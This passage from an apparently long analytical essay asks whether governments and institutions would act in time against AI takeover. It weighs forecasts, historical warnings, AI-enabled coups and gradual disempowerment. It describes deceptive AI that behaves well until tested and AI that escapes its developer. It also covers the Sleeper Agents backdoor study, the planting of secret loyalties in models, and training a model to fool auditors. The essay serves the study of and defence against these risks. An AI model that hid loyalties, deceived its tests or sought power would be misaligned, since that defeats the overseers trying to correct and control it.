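How well AI meets the condition about speed depends on how fast takeoff is. In *AI 2027*, about three months pass between the first evidence against Agent-4 and the last plausible chance to stop it. California took about 19 months to get from its first bill on the most advanced AI models, which the governor vetoed, to a milder one that became law. A legislature working at that pace would act too late in *AI 2027*, but would have plenty of time if AI took decades to change the world.

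Schubert himself named AGI as a possible example of a danger that people can't easily observe. Some signs are already visible. A commentary in The Japan Times (2025) described "bright red flags" in AI behaviour that researchers had called deceptive and self-preserving. But an AI that behaved well until it was strong enough to win would hide the danger it posed, and people would need better tests to detect it, however much attention they paid.

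Many voters say they worry about AI when asked. In a YouGov survey in April 2023, 46% of Americans said they were concerned that AI could end the human race, and 69% supported a six-month pause. But saying so to a pollster takes little effort, and the answers don't show whether anyone would put the issue ahead of prices or immigration when voting. AI will probably become a more prominent issue as it affects people's jobs, but those voters may demand protection for their jobs rather than protection from a takeover.

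Of the reasons people fail to act on a danger they can see, conflict and free riding apply most clearly to AI. Companies and governments say they cannot slow down because a rival would not. In one respect the incentives are better than for climate change, where a country that pollutes passes most of the damage on to others. A misaligned AI would threaten the company and country that built it, probably before anyone else, so they have a selfish reason to be careful. But this restrains only leaders who believe in the danger, since the others see the situation as just a race.

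Nobody knows how technically difficult alignment will be, so MIRI and Karnofsky can look at the same research and reach very different estimates.

Schubert points out that the first two conditions, and in a way the third, are about seeing the disaster in time, while the last two are about being able to respond. People need both, and growing public concern about AI helps mainly with seeing the danger.

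He also guesses that forecasters expect roughly the same amount of sleepwalking for every danger, and so overestimate it for easy problems and underestimate it for hard ones. By his own list, AI looks more like climate change or the crisis of 1914 than like a typical industrial hazard, so the general bias is only a modest reason for comfort.

### Forecasts that prevent what they predict

Suppose a forecaster announces that a town will probably flood, so the town builds a dyke and no flood comes. The forecast was wrong, although the forecaster may have judged the river correctly. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* contrasts such cases with predictions of when the Sun will swallow the Earth, which have no effect on the Sun.

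Schubert thinks this may explain why people predict disasters instead of just warning of them. "There will be a disaster if nobody acts" is not very alarming, since everyone knows that somebody will act. Saying flatly that disaster is likely is more effective. Climate scientists tend to be more cautious in their papers than in the popular press, perhaps because they fear that a forecast that counted on new climate policies would weaken the pressure to adopt them. An optimistic forecast can also turn out wrong because people hear it and stop trying.

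The effect is easy to write down. Let *q* be the published probability of a disaster and *f*(*q*) the real probability after people have reacted to the forecast. Suppose, with invented numbers, that

*f*(*q*) = 0.6 − 0.5*q*

If a risk is 60% when nobody pays attention to the forecast, and falls by half a percentage point for each point forecast, then publishing 60% brings the real risk down to 30%. Reassuring everybody by publishing 0% leaves it at 60%. A forecast of 40% is accurate, because 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4. A commenter on the self-defeating predictions essay pointed out that an accurate forecast always exists if the risk responds smoothly to the forecast, so an honest forecaster can usually publish one.

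If people react all at once, there may be no forecast that stays accurate after they respond to it. Suppose governments ignore every forecast below 50%, leaving the risk at 60%, but cut the risk to 10% as soon as a forecast reaches 50%. Then any forecast below 50% is too low, and any forecast of 50% or more is too high.

Forecasters can solve this by publishing two conditional forecasts, in this case 60% if governments do nothing and 10% if they act. A government response would not make either forecast wrong, and the difference between them shows how much action would reduce the risk. If two people disagree about the total risk from AI, comparing their conditional forecasts would also show whether they disagree about the technology or about how much companies and governments will do.

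Old warnings can be hard to learn from. When a predicted disaster does not happen, it can be very difficult to tell whether people prevented it or the danger was never serious.

### Barnett and the inattentive public

In November 2023 the researcher Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett who wrote about extinction with Scher) applied similar reasoning to AI. He complained that many AI risk stories assume what he called an inattentive humanity, which will either notice the danger too late or do little about it.

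Most authors leave the assumption unstated, but Barnett found an explicit example in a story the researcher Marius Hobbhahn had published the year before. In the story, someone uses AI to make a virus that kills about 1,000 people, another model tries to escape its datacentre, and a medical model hacks a large cluster of chips. The public forgets each incident in a few days, as it would an oil spill. Schubert had found this implausible. He said that people understand oil spills and don't expect many more to follow each one, but that harm from a poorly understood technology that becomes more powerful every year would frighten them much more.

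Barnett thought the events of 2023 had strengthened Schubert's point. President Biden issued an executive order on AI safety, Britain held an international summit, Congress held a hearing, and leading AI scientists signed a statement that named extinction as a risk. All of this happened before AI had done much harm. Barnett also thought the timing showed that the new language models had prompted most of it, rather than a campaign by people who were already worried.

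He expected the rules to become stricter and broader as AI improved, because people often think ahead, listen to experts, and naturally care about not being killed by AI. He also expected AI to improve noticeably over several years, which would give researchers time to demonstrate its faults. He wanted people who worry about AI to stop planning as if everyone else would ignore the danger, and to concentrate on the problems others were likely to miss. His example was the risk that the values of AI systems would drift over the long term.

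### The fire alarm that may never ring

Barnett also had to answer Yudkowsky, who had argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that no event would ever bring general agreement that it was time to act. Yudkowsky began with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who had students fill in a questionnaire while smoke poured into the room. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time. In five of eight groups of three, nobody reported it, even when the smoke made them cough. Students sitting with two actors who pretended not to care reported it only 10% of the time.

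Yudkowsky's explanation is that each student looks calm to avoid seeming foolish, sees the others looking calm, and concludes there is no emergency. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, since most alarms are false. But everyone hears it and knows everyone else has heard it, so nobody is embarrassed to leave.

He thought people would always be able to dispute the signs of danger from AI. Even experts close to a breakthrough may not realise how close they are. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw the first one. AI researchers judge how far off AGI is by how hard their work feels, but work at the leading edge always feels hard.

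Barnett replied that this was part of a wider picture in which AI would have almost no visible effect until shortly before it took over. In 2011 Yudkowsky had described a "brain in a box in a basement", built by a small team and improving itself within weeks or hours. Nobody would regulate such a project, because nobody outside it would know it mattered. In reality, hundreds of millions of people were using AI, and governments had begun to respond.

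He was right about the basement, but the argument in the 2017 essay doesn't depend on a hidden project. It requires only signs that people can explain away, and that part has held up better. The 2023 statement on extinction served partly as a fire alarm, since a politician could now repeat the concern without looking eccentric, but it did not produce agreement on what to do or when. Three years later, Thompson (2026) was still asking in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* whether AI is a normal technology.

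### How Barnett's reasoning has fared

Barnett made one prediction precise enough to test. He gave a probability of 60% to 90% that before 2035 the United States would adopt AI safety regulations with sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models. His examples of suitable methods included testing a model in a realistic simulation, altering its internal settings and then questioning it, and using a second model as a lie detector. He did not claim that any of them was foolproof.

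The prediction hasn't been resolved yet, and its range makes it hard to score. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where 0 is perfect and a 50% forecast always scores 0.25. If the rules come in time, a 60% forecast will score 0.16 and a 90% forecast will score 0.01. If they don't, the scores will be 0.36 and 0.81.

Barnett's reasoning can be tested sooner, and his main evidence has weakened since he wrote. Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. A commentary in The Japan Times noted that the new administration had also hollowed out the body that tested AI models, and that the summits Britain had started had dropped "safety" from their name. California had rejected its first bill on advanced models in September 2024. The commentary criticized lawmakers for losing interest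 just as AI began to look harder to control, the opposite of what Barnett expected.

The states have since done better. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 against a proposal to stop them regulating AI for ten years. That September California passed a law, SB 53, that requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. These include a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. New York followed in December with its own law, the RAISE Act, but that month Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

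SB 53 considerably supports Barnett's view. He predicted that legislators would come to worry about AI deception in particular, and within two years a state had passed a law that addresses it. But the law requires companies to report deception they have found, without requiring them to use the tests he described. Whether a state law would count as adoption "in the United States" is also debatable, though California matters more than most states because so many leading developers have their headquarters there.

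Barnett correctly predicted that people would notice the danger, but so far governments have not responded more and more strongly as it grew. A single election reversed federal policy. A forecast that people will act has to allow for the possibility that they will later stop, and Barnett's three reasons did not. The incidents of summer 2026 brought AI safety back onto the national agenda, but an intermittent response can easily be absent when it is needed.

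### The argument from ordinary resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are hopeful, though they don't expect governments to do anything remarkable. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades while people adapted. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products, and getting businesses and public bodies to adopt them. Adoption is slow even when invention is quick, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Hospitals that installed a tool for predicting sepsis, for example, found that it missed two-thirds of cases, even though it had seemed accurate in the developer's tests.

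They think this slowness protects people, because an organisation will not give an AI important decisions until it has done well at less important ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible broke traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owner would switch it off long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. They regard deception as an engineering problem, which developers can study with the help of other AI systems and by examining a model's internal workings.

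Narayanan and Kapoor also reply to the argument that competition will force everyone to be careless. Companies have often raced to cut safety costs, as American steamboat owners, meatpackers and clothing factories did, but these races ended when regulation made companies bear the cost of their accidents. Among makers of self-driving cars, Waymo, the careful company, has done best. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, and Cruise fell behind after losing its licence.

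They give a counterexample themselves. Regulators were slow to act on social media, where it is hard to prove that a company's algorithm caused a particular harm. When a car crashes, people usually know whom to blame. The harms of AI may be hard to trace, like those of social media, or easy to trace, like those of car crashes.

They mainly recommend resilience, the ability to take a shock and recover from it, through measures such as better computer security, early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and expertise within government. They oppose attempts to keep powerful AI in a few hands, because a single leak or failure would then leave everyone exposed. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* adds that "normal" does not mean predictable, and that institutions will have to react nimbly to effects nobody foresaw.

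This explains how people avert disasters without heroism, which Schubert's view did not. A hospital manager can cancel a bad product without having heard of AI takeover. But the explanation depends on faults appearing early and in small ways. A system that behaved well because it detected that it was being tested would pass the paperclip errand and every later test. The protection also comes mostly from slow adoption, and an AI that escaped from its developer during testing could do harm before anyone had adopted it. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis, although armies are among the institutions an AI would most need to control.

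The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects several premises of *AI as Normal Technology*, including slow adoption, limits on the speed of AI progress, and the idea that people can control AI without aligning it. If AI Futures is right about speed, most of the resilience argument fails, because the industries it cites had decades to learn from their accidents.

The evidence on whether governments are building resilience is also discouraging. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, their 2026 reply to Thompson, Narayanan and Kapoor describe American policy on resilience as "underwhelming". They were still waiting for concrete federal action even on measures that both sides of the AI debate support, such as auditing and transparency. They blame decades of accumulated procedure and too many people with a veto.

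Narayanan and Kapoor still think their approach is the best one. When worms first spread across the internet, teenagers could bring down major websites, and the defenders recovered through better software and rewards for reporting flaws, without restricting access to computers. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that this was painful, and that AI will put schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk. They therefore show that ordinary institutions could cope with a lot, but they also say that the American government has hardly started.

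### Four warnings from the past

The view that people usually act once they see a danger rests mainly on the historical record. The four cases below include two that optimists often cite and two that pessimists do. The costs are rough estimates by governments, international bodies and researchers.

| Case | First clear warning | Who acted, and when | Cost | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 2000 problem | 1971, by the programmer Bob Bemer | Companies and governments, mostly from the mid-1990s | About $100 billion in the US; $300–600 billion worldwide | Few serious failures |
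| Ozone layer | 1974, by the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland | The US banned most aerosol uses in 1978; a worldwide treaty followed in 1987 | About $235 billion over more than 70 years | Disaster averted; the layer is recovering |
| Financial crisis | 2005, by the economist Raghuram Rajan, among others | Central banks and governments, mainly after the panic began | $700 billion authorised for the US rescue; more than 8 million American jobs lost | Crisis not averted; a second Great Depression perhaps was |
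| COVID-19 | Years of general warnings; a specific one on 31 December 2019 | A few Asian governments within days; most Western ones in March 2020 | About $13.8 trillion in lost output by 2024 | About 15 million excess deaths in two years |

The Year 2000 problem arose because many programs stored only the last two digits of the year and might have mistaken 2000 for 1900. Schubert cites it as an averted disaster, but many others regard it as a false alarm. Sceptics point to Italy, which started late and spent little, yet had hardly any trouble. But late starters could install corrections that software makers had already written for their American customers. Some of the faults that people missed were harmful. A hospital computer in Sheffield gave more than 150 pregnant women the wrong risk of Down's syndrome, and American intelligence agencies lost the use of some spy satellite images for several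 hours. The danger was probably real, but the worst predictions, of failing power grids and accidental missile launches, were probably overstated.

The protection of the ozone layer is the best evidence for this view. Molina and Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would rise into the stratosphere and destroy the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. DuPont, the largest producer, at first resisted regulation. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole over Antarctica, and two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which they later tightened repeatedly. The chemistry is well understood, so in this case we can be fairly sure that the action mattered. A team led by the NASA scientist Paul Newman modelled a world without the treaty and found that two-thirds of the ozone layer would have been destroyed by 2065.

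The 2008 financial crisis happened despite an early warning. At a conference of central bankers in 2005, Rajan warned that bankers' pay encouraged them to take hidden risks that could bring down the whole financial system. Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury Secretary, called the premise of Rajan's paper "slightly Luddite". The risks were in complicated securities that even their owners did not understand, and the people involved were making money. After the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, Congress took less than three weeks to pass a rescue that would have been unthinkable a year before. An official US inquiry later concluded that the crisis had been avoidable.

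Governments had even more warning of a pandemic. In September 2019 an expert board set up by the World Bank and the World Health Organization reported that the world was not prepared for a fast-moving respiratory disease. Officials in Taiwan, who remembered the SARS outbreak of 2003, began checking passengers from Wuhan on the last day of 2019, and Taiwan recorded seven COVID-19 deaths in all of 2020. Most Western governments waited to act until the virus was spreading widely. They then did more than almost anyone had predicted, closing much of their economies and paying for vaccines that were ready within a year. Researchers at Imperial College London estimated that vaccination prevented between 14 and 20 million deaths in its first year.

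People acted in all four cases, so Schubert is right that forecasters should expect a response. But most of the response came before the harm only in the cases of ozone and the Year 2000 problem, and those two dangers hardly meet his conditions. Programmers knew the date of the Year 2000 problem and how to fix it, and no company gained by leaving its own systems broken. A few firms made most of the chlorofluorocarbons, and they could sell substitutes. In the other two cases, bankers could not see their danger clearly, and the virus spread faster than most governments could decide what to do.

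Late action still helped a lot in 2008 and 2020 because banks can be refinanced and most people survive COVID-19. It would help much less against a takeover. By the time harm on that scale had convinced a government to act, the AI might control the means of responding. AI also has no fixed deadline like the one that kept companies from putting off their Year 2000 repairs indefinitely.

### Why hand-picked cases prove little

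We can't infer from these four cases how often people avert disasters, because the cases are famous for how they ended. A different selection could support almost any conclusion, and Schubert's critics easily listed failures to set against his successes. One commenter on *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* said the only way to test for the bias was to collect a representative sample of warnings and see how they turned out, but admitted that this would be hard.

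Choosing cases by outcome distorts the evidence in several ways. Someone who collects disasters will usually find a person who predicted them, because people make so many predictions, and will overlook the thousands of similar warnings that came to nothing. A researcher collecting disasters that never happened will count false alarms as successes. Humanity's unbroken record of survival is also less reassuring than it looks, because nobody would be left to record a case in which humanity died out.

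To get a fair sample, a researcher would choose the warnings before looking at the results. She might take every hazard that national science academies or government risk registers described as serious between, say, 1950 and 2000. For each one, she would record what the experts expected if nobody acted, who acted and when, and how much harm followed. She would then need to estimate what would have happened without that action, using a method such as a physical model, as for ozone, or a comparison with places that did less, as with Italy or Taiwan. Finally, she would score each hazard on Schubert's five conditions to compare AI with the dangers it most resembles.

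Estimating how often people avert disasters would require a large sample. If they averted 14 out of 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 48% to 85%. The estimate for dangers like AI would be even less precise, because only a few of the 20 would be fast, hard to observe and caught up in a rivalry between great powers.

Even if people usually act once they see a danger, they might not act often enough. If AI brought five separate dangers, any of which could lead to a lasting loss of control, and people dealt with each one 90% of the time, they would get through all five only 59% of the time. Usually acting is more reassuring for floods and recessions, because a society can survive occasional failures to deal with them.

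### Strong action, badly aimed

People can also act vigorously but in the wrong way. Many businesses kept disinfecting surfaces long after it was clear that COVID-19 spread mainly through the air. Barnett grants much of this. He was more worried about hasty, badly designed AI rules than about having no rules, and he used American copyright law as an example. In 1998 Congress made it illegal to break the digital locks on films and music, even for people who infringed no copyright, and some critics believe this discouraged computer security research.

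Nick Bostrom had a more extreme version of the worry. In an interview quoted in *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, he said that people were still not concerned enough about AI, but that public fear was like "a big wrecking ball" that nobody could steer precisely. He thought it unlikely, but no longer negligible, that a surge of public fear would stop advanced AI from ever being built, and he would regard that outcome as a tragedy. Bensinger answered that too weak a reaction was far more likely, but that if humanity survives, society will probably have overreacted to some extent, because realistic successes are messy.

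*Bostrom Goes Unheard* also quotes the AI safety researcher Rob Miles, who predicts that society will make both errors at once, taking dramatic steps that hardly help and failing to take simple ones that would help a lot. This seems the most plausible of the three positions. It fits COVID-19, when some governments closed parks and playgrounds but were slow to improve ventilation in schools.

However, people disagree about which actions are well aimed because they hold different beliefs about AI. MIRI thinks a worldwide ban on superintelligence is the only measure that might work. Narayanan and Kapoor think it would be a mistake to restrict powerful AI to a few monitored developers, because this would concentrate power and weaken everyone's defences. A reviewer for Jotwell, a website where legal scholars recommend new work, notes that their objections do not extend to laws against present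 harms such as deepfakes and misinformation. Such laws may be popular and worthwhile, but they would do little to stop a takeover, and a government that passed several could easily believe it had dealt with the dangers of AI.

Barnett's forecast depends heavily on the word "sensible" for the same reason. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, told him that he still did not expect governments to require any test that a deceptive AI could not fool. Barnett expected regulators to improve their tests as evidence of deception accumulated. That would work if early deceptive models were easy enough to catch and regulators learned from them before models became better at deception. Otherwise, the United States could adopt a deception test well before 2035, and officials could use the results to approve the kind of system the test was supposed to stop.

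## The view that some people or institutions would cause or assist a takeover

Some researchers worry more about people who would knowingly cause or assist an AI takeover because they expected to gain than about organisations that would fail to prevent one. Most arguments about institutions and AI concern the second group, which would prevent a disaster if they understood it and could agree on a remedy. DuPont, for example, resisted the first rules on chlorofluorocarbons to protect its sales, but nobody there wanted to destroy the ozone layer.

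Intent matters separately from competence because competence makes a hostile institution more dangerous. In 1993 members of the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax from the roof of a building in Tokyo, but they had grown a strain used in animal vaccines, and nobody is known to have caught the disease. Two years later they released impure sarin on the Tokyo subway and killed more than a dozen people, but better scientists with the same aims would have killed many more.

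A leader might use obedient AI to seize power, or people might knowingly help a misaligned AI do the same. Institutions might also stop serving people without anyone choosing that outcome. If the AI keeps obeying a human ruler, the result is a human takeover rather than an AI takeover. But a ruler who hands the army and the police to AI systems may lose control of them.

### Coups without accomplices

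On 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. An army commander later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag the lawmakers out of the chamber. The soldiers did not remove them, 190 lawmakers voted unanimously to end martial law, and Yoon complied within hours. When the Constitutional Court removed him from office the following April, it credited the citizens who had resisted and the soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

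Even a dictator needs soldiers to fight, officials to administer and workers to keep the economy running, and any of them can refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that AI could remove this protection, because a ruler who could replace these people with AI would no longer need their consent. They have in mind systems that outperform the best human experts at skills such as strategy, weapons design and hacking. They think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officers and the leaders of AI companies, and that a coup could happen even in an established democracy. Davidson researched takeoff speeds before he studied coups, according to the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025).

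In the simplest route, military AI is openly loyal to a head of state. He insists that it put his orders above the law, and competition with foreign armies rushes it into service before anyone has added safeguards. Strikes and civil disobedience would then achieve little, because AI could do the strikers' work. The ruler could eventually replace even the people who had helped him.

A model's loyalty could also be secret. The head of an AI company might instruct its AI researchers to build a hidden allegiance to him into the next model. That model would pass the allegiance on to its successors, and an army might eventually buy one of them. Few people would need to know, perhaps only the head of the company.

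Researchers at Anthropic have shown that developers can hide behaviour in a model in this way. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and his colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The usual safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. Training the models on examples that provoked it often made them better at recognising the real trigger. The researchers planted the behaviour deliberately, as a plotter would, so the experiment is only limited evidence that a model would develop hidden aims by accident, but better evidence that someone could give it secret loyalties.

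A small group might keep the most capable AI to itself. If AI automates AI research, one company could pull far ahead, and its leaders could restrict the best systems to a few people, citing security. Those people could use the systems to design weapons without human engineers who might inform on them, or to hack the regular army's robots and drones. They might not need to control the whole army, since some past coups succeeded with a few battalions while the rest stayed out of it.

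### The proposed safeguards

Davidson and his co-authors want developers to train AI to refuse to help with a coup. Developers would also write this rule into their government contracts. AI that does research should also refuse to plant hidden loyalties or get around security. Independent groups would test whether the rules held, and auditors would search models for secret loyalties. Computer security would have to keep out the developers' own executives as well as foreign spies. Developers would disclose what their systems can do and how they use their computing power, and they would give several independent bodies access to the most advanced capabilities.

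Governments would make these measures compulsory and hire technical experts for the legislature as well as the executive. They would buy military AI from more than one supplier and make sure no single person commanded enough of it to stage a coup. They would also avoid merging all advanced AI development into one project unless other dangers made that necessary.

The plan's obvious weakness is that it needs the cooperation of the people it is meant to restrain. One reader of *AI-enabled coups* imagined a cynical leader responding to the danger by putting his own allies in charge of the AI laboratories, so that any coup would favor him. Another reader feared hackers as much as leaders, since someone who secretly altered a model's training could make it follow someone else's orders. The plan is therefore most useful if governments and companies adopt it early, before any leader has much to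 gain from blocking it.

People also disagree about how much an AI should judge for itself. An AI that follows every order will follow a plotter's, but one that refuses whenever it disapproves is harder to correct if its values turn out to be bad. Some readers thought this made obedience to humans the safer choice despite the danger of a coup. Others pointed out that companies needn't build their internal tools on "helpful-only" models, which refuse nothing. They could make such a model for a particular test and delete it afterwards.

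In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Barak argues that relying on an AI's character to stop a power grab will fail. A human official can go home, read the news and realise that an order is part of something larger, but an AI working in a classified facility sees only what its users show it. Barak is glad that Edward Snowden exposed American surveillance, yet he would not want an "AI Snowden" that decided for itself which secrets to leak. He would instead give powerful AI to the bodies that oversee the government, and to the press and the public. An AI inspector could be allowed to read more secret files than any human inspector because its memory can be erased afterwards, and nobody could hide wrongdoing from it in a large volume of documents.

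This is a good argument against expecting AI to recognise every coup, but a weaker one against giving it narrow rules. An AI needs little knowledge of politics to refuse to write a hidden loyalty into its successor. Barak's own remedy also needs courts and legislatures that are willing to look, and he says both have been much slower than the executive to adapt to AI.

### Would a human ruler be worse than an AI?

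Davidson (2025) leans towards the view that rule by one person would be worse than rule by a misaligned AI, though many people would choose the person. He labels the piece, *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, a rough note.

Davidson first compares how people and AI acquire their values. Evolution often rewarded humans for selfishness and cruelty, and ordinary life still does when nobody is watching. Developers try to reward AI only for good behaviour, and they can monitor its actions, and to some extent its thinking, far more closely than anyone can monitor a child's. Davidson also finds current AI systems kinder, more honest and more patient than most people. He therefore expects a typical future AI to meet human moral standards better than a randomly chosen human would.

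But neither the typical AI nor the typical human seizes power. Davidson points out that the comparison has to be between an AI that did and a human who did, and that this favours the human in one respect. People's values vary within a range we know something about, whereas AI values could turn out to be almost anything. Suppose, with invented scores for moral quality, that humans average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, that AI systems average 1 with a standard deviation of 3, that both follow a bell curve, and that only those scoring below −1 would seize power. The average human who seizes power then scores about −1.5 and the average AI that does so about −2.8, even though AI systems as a whole score higher than humans on average.

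Davidson doesn't think a single cut-off like this is quite right. In his view, whether an AI seizes power depends mainly on whether it respects laws and accepts human correction, and only partly on how good its long-term goals are. Training might fail to make it accept correction but still give it fairly decent goals. The people most willing to seize power, by contrast, are likely to be unusually narcissistic, manipulative or callous. He thinks they are also more likely than an AI to be sadistic or vengeful and to make terrible mistakes. He grants that a ruler with total security and unlimited wealth would have less reason to mistreat anyone.

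The most persuasive reply in the LessWrong discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* comes from Hubinger, who posts as evhub. He accepts the argument if alignment turns out to be easy but rejects it if alignment is hard. He expects developers to rely more and more on training that rewards results, such as finished code or solved problems, instead of training based on human approval. Such training makes an AI more likely to want to take over, and it worsens the values of an AI that does. Davidson mentions the same trend in his note and lists drives that this training might produce, such as making progress every minute or avoiding anything the task doesn't strictly require. He says an AI with these drives might do something mostly worthless with the future.

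Another commenter added that AI systems trained by reward have often learned goals their trainers never intended, and that an AI with a strange goal might have no use for people. Most things humans want involve other people, even if only to intimidate them. Unlike extinction, a tyranny that leaves people alive can end. Someone replied that no ruler has been able to replace everyone with obedient machines, so we can't infer from history how many people a ruler would keep alive once he no longer needed them.

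The reply seems stronger than Davidson's conclusion, because people have already failed to align the AI in question. His argument still shows that promising a human will remain in control isn't enough to justify a project.

The comparison between human and AI takeover is also dangerous, because a company head could easily use it to persuade himself that a coup is justified. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* supposed that a human takeover would destroy 10% of the value of the future and an AI takeover nearly all of it. On those assumptions, a coup that ended the race to build AI, and so removed the risk of AI takeover, would be worth having whenever that risk was above 10%.

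The conclusion changes if some risk remains after the coup. Let *h* be the share of the future's value that the coup destroys, *p* the risk of AI takeover without the coup and *r* the risk after it. The coup improves matters only if

(1 − *h*) × (1 − *r*) > 1 − *p*

With *h* at 10% and *p* at 30%, *r* has to be below about 22%. Reducing the risk from 30% to 25% would not be enough.

A coup may well leave a large risk of AI takeover, or even increase it. Most people would oppose the plotters, who therefore couldn't use many humans to supervise their AI while it seized power. The plotters might also train it to fool auditors, and might follow plans they did not fully understand. If the AI still handed power back to them, it was probably well aligned, which would mean the risk had been low all along. One participant therefore thought the risk would be much lower after a successful coup, but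 that the coup itself would have done little to reduce it. Another disagreed, because the race between countries would continue and a misaligned AI might keep its human ruler in place while he was useful.

### People who help a misaligned AI

A misaligned AI that needed human help would have to persuade only some people. A participant in the discussion of *AI-enabled coups* describes a divide-and-rule strategy in which the AI offers greedy people more power and gains influence each time they accept. He compares this to the Spanish conquest of the Americas. Hernán Cortés arrived in Mexico in 1519 with a few hundred soldiers, but tens of thousands of warriors from Tlaxcala and other cities joined him because they hated the Aztecs. The Tlaxcalans won privileges from the victory but lived under Spanish rule for the next three hundred years.

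Human allies would be most valuable to an AI of modest ability. They could rent laboratories, sign contracts, carry equipment and reassure officials. In Carlsmith's calculation, they raise the AI's chance of success even if its own abilities don't improve. The sympathisers who help with the supervirus in Kendiukhov's example play this role, as do the people Sable recruits in Yudkowsky and Soares's story.

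Some people might help out of conviction. Richard Sutton, who shared the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, argued in a 2023 talk called "AI Succession" that the transfer of power from humans to AI is inevitable and that people should prepare for it rather than resist it. Sutton was talking about the long-term future and was not urging anyone to help an AI seize power, but someone with a cruder version of this view might see no reason to stop one.

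Others might help out of malice or for amusement. In April 2023 an anonymous user gave an AI agent called ChaosGPT the goals of destroying humanity and establishing global dominance. It searched the web for information about powerful nuclear weapons and posted threats on Twitter, but achieved nothing else. At least one person, then, was willing to give an AI such an order, perhaps as a joke, although the system could not carry it out.

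Fewer people would knowingly help an AI take over than it might seem. An ambitious general who accepts an AI's plan for a coup usually believes that he is using the AI. He is willing to act against the public but misunderstands the AI, so evidence that it was misaligned might change his mind, even though an appeal to democracy would not. Someone who wants AI to replace humanity would welcome that evidence. The only ways to stop such a person are to keep dangerous systems out of reach and to make sure that a takeover would need more than a handful of helpers.

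Rules against illegitimate power-seeking would make divide and rule harder, because an AI could less easily offer people power. Many safeguards against coups would also work directly against misaligned AI. An auditor searching for a loyalty that a chief executive planted in a model may find one that arose by accident. Security that stops an executive from tampering with a model may also stop the current model from tampering with its successor.

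### Drift without a villain

People could lose control even if nobody wanted power and every AI did what its owner asked. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well today partly because they can't function without human participation. People steer these systems deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but also just by being necessary. We overlook this second kind of influence because we have always had it.

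In the United States, consumers account for roughly 70% of spending and wages for roughly 60% of national income. A company sells coffee because people have money to buy it, and most of them have money because somebody needs their work. The government also depends on these workers, because income and payroll taxes provide more than four-fifths of federal revenue. If AI did nearly all the work, most people would no longer get their money from wages. A state funded by taxes from AI companies would have much less reason to care whether its citizens were healthy, educated or content.

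Each step towards that state would look sensible. As in Critch's production web, companies that kept humans in charge would fall behind. Investors would prefer a workforce that can be copied and never sleeps. Employers have to pay payroll taxes and follow safety laws for human workers but not for software. Students would avoid professions that seemed likely to disappear, which would make human experts scarcer and give employers another reason to automate.

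Kulveit and his colleagues think that trouble in one part of society would spread to the others. Companies that profit by replacing workers can spend some of the profit on lobbying and shaping public opinion. Friendlier laws and attitudes then let them replace more workers. Culture would also change independently, as AI systems made more of the art and news and became people's companions. The government might use AI to influence what citizens believe and make it harder for them to organise. People who tried to protect their economic position through politics would find that their political influence had shrunk too.

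A small calculation shows why the links between these systems matter. Suppose that every point of economic influence people lose costs them *a* points of political influence, and that every point of political influence they lose costs them *b* points of economic influence. An initial economic loss *L* then grows to

*L* / (1 − *a* × *b*)

If *a* and *b* are both 0.5, a loss of 10 points grows to about 13. If both are 0.9, it grows to about 53, and if their product reaches 1, the losses keep growing without limit. Nobody has measured these quantities for AI, so we can't tell from the argument which case we are in.

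In the milder outcome, which the paper calls relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable, perhaps on a state income, but no longer influence what the economy is for. In the worse one, absolute disempowerment, they can't afford land, energy or, eventually, food, because AI-run businesses outbid them. Kulveit and his colleagues say that aligning individual AI systems would not be enough to prevent disempowerment, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

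Oil states provide some evidence about governments that do not need their citizens' taxes. In a 2001 study of more than 100 countries, Michael Ross found that oil wealth was associated with less democracy. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and reported in 2011 that oil did not make them more authoritarian. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remains one. A government's need for taxes may therefore matter less once strong institutions exist, but even Norway needs people to run its hospitals and serve in its army.

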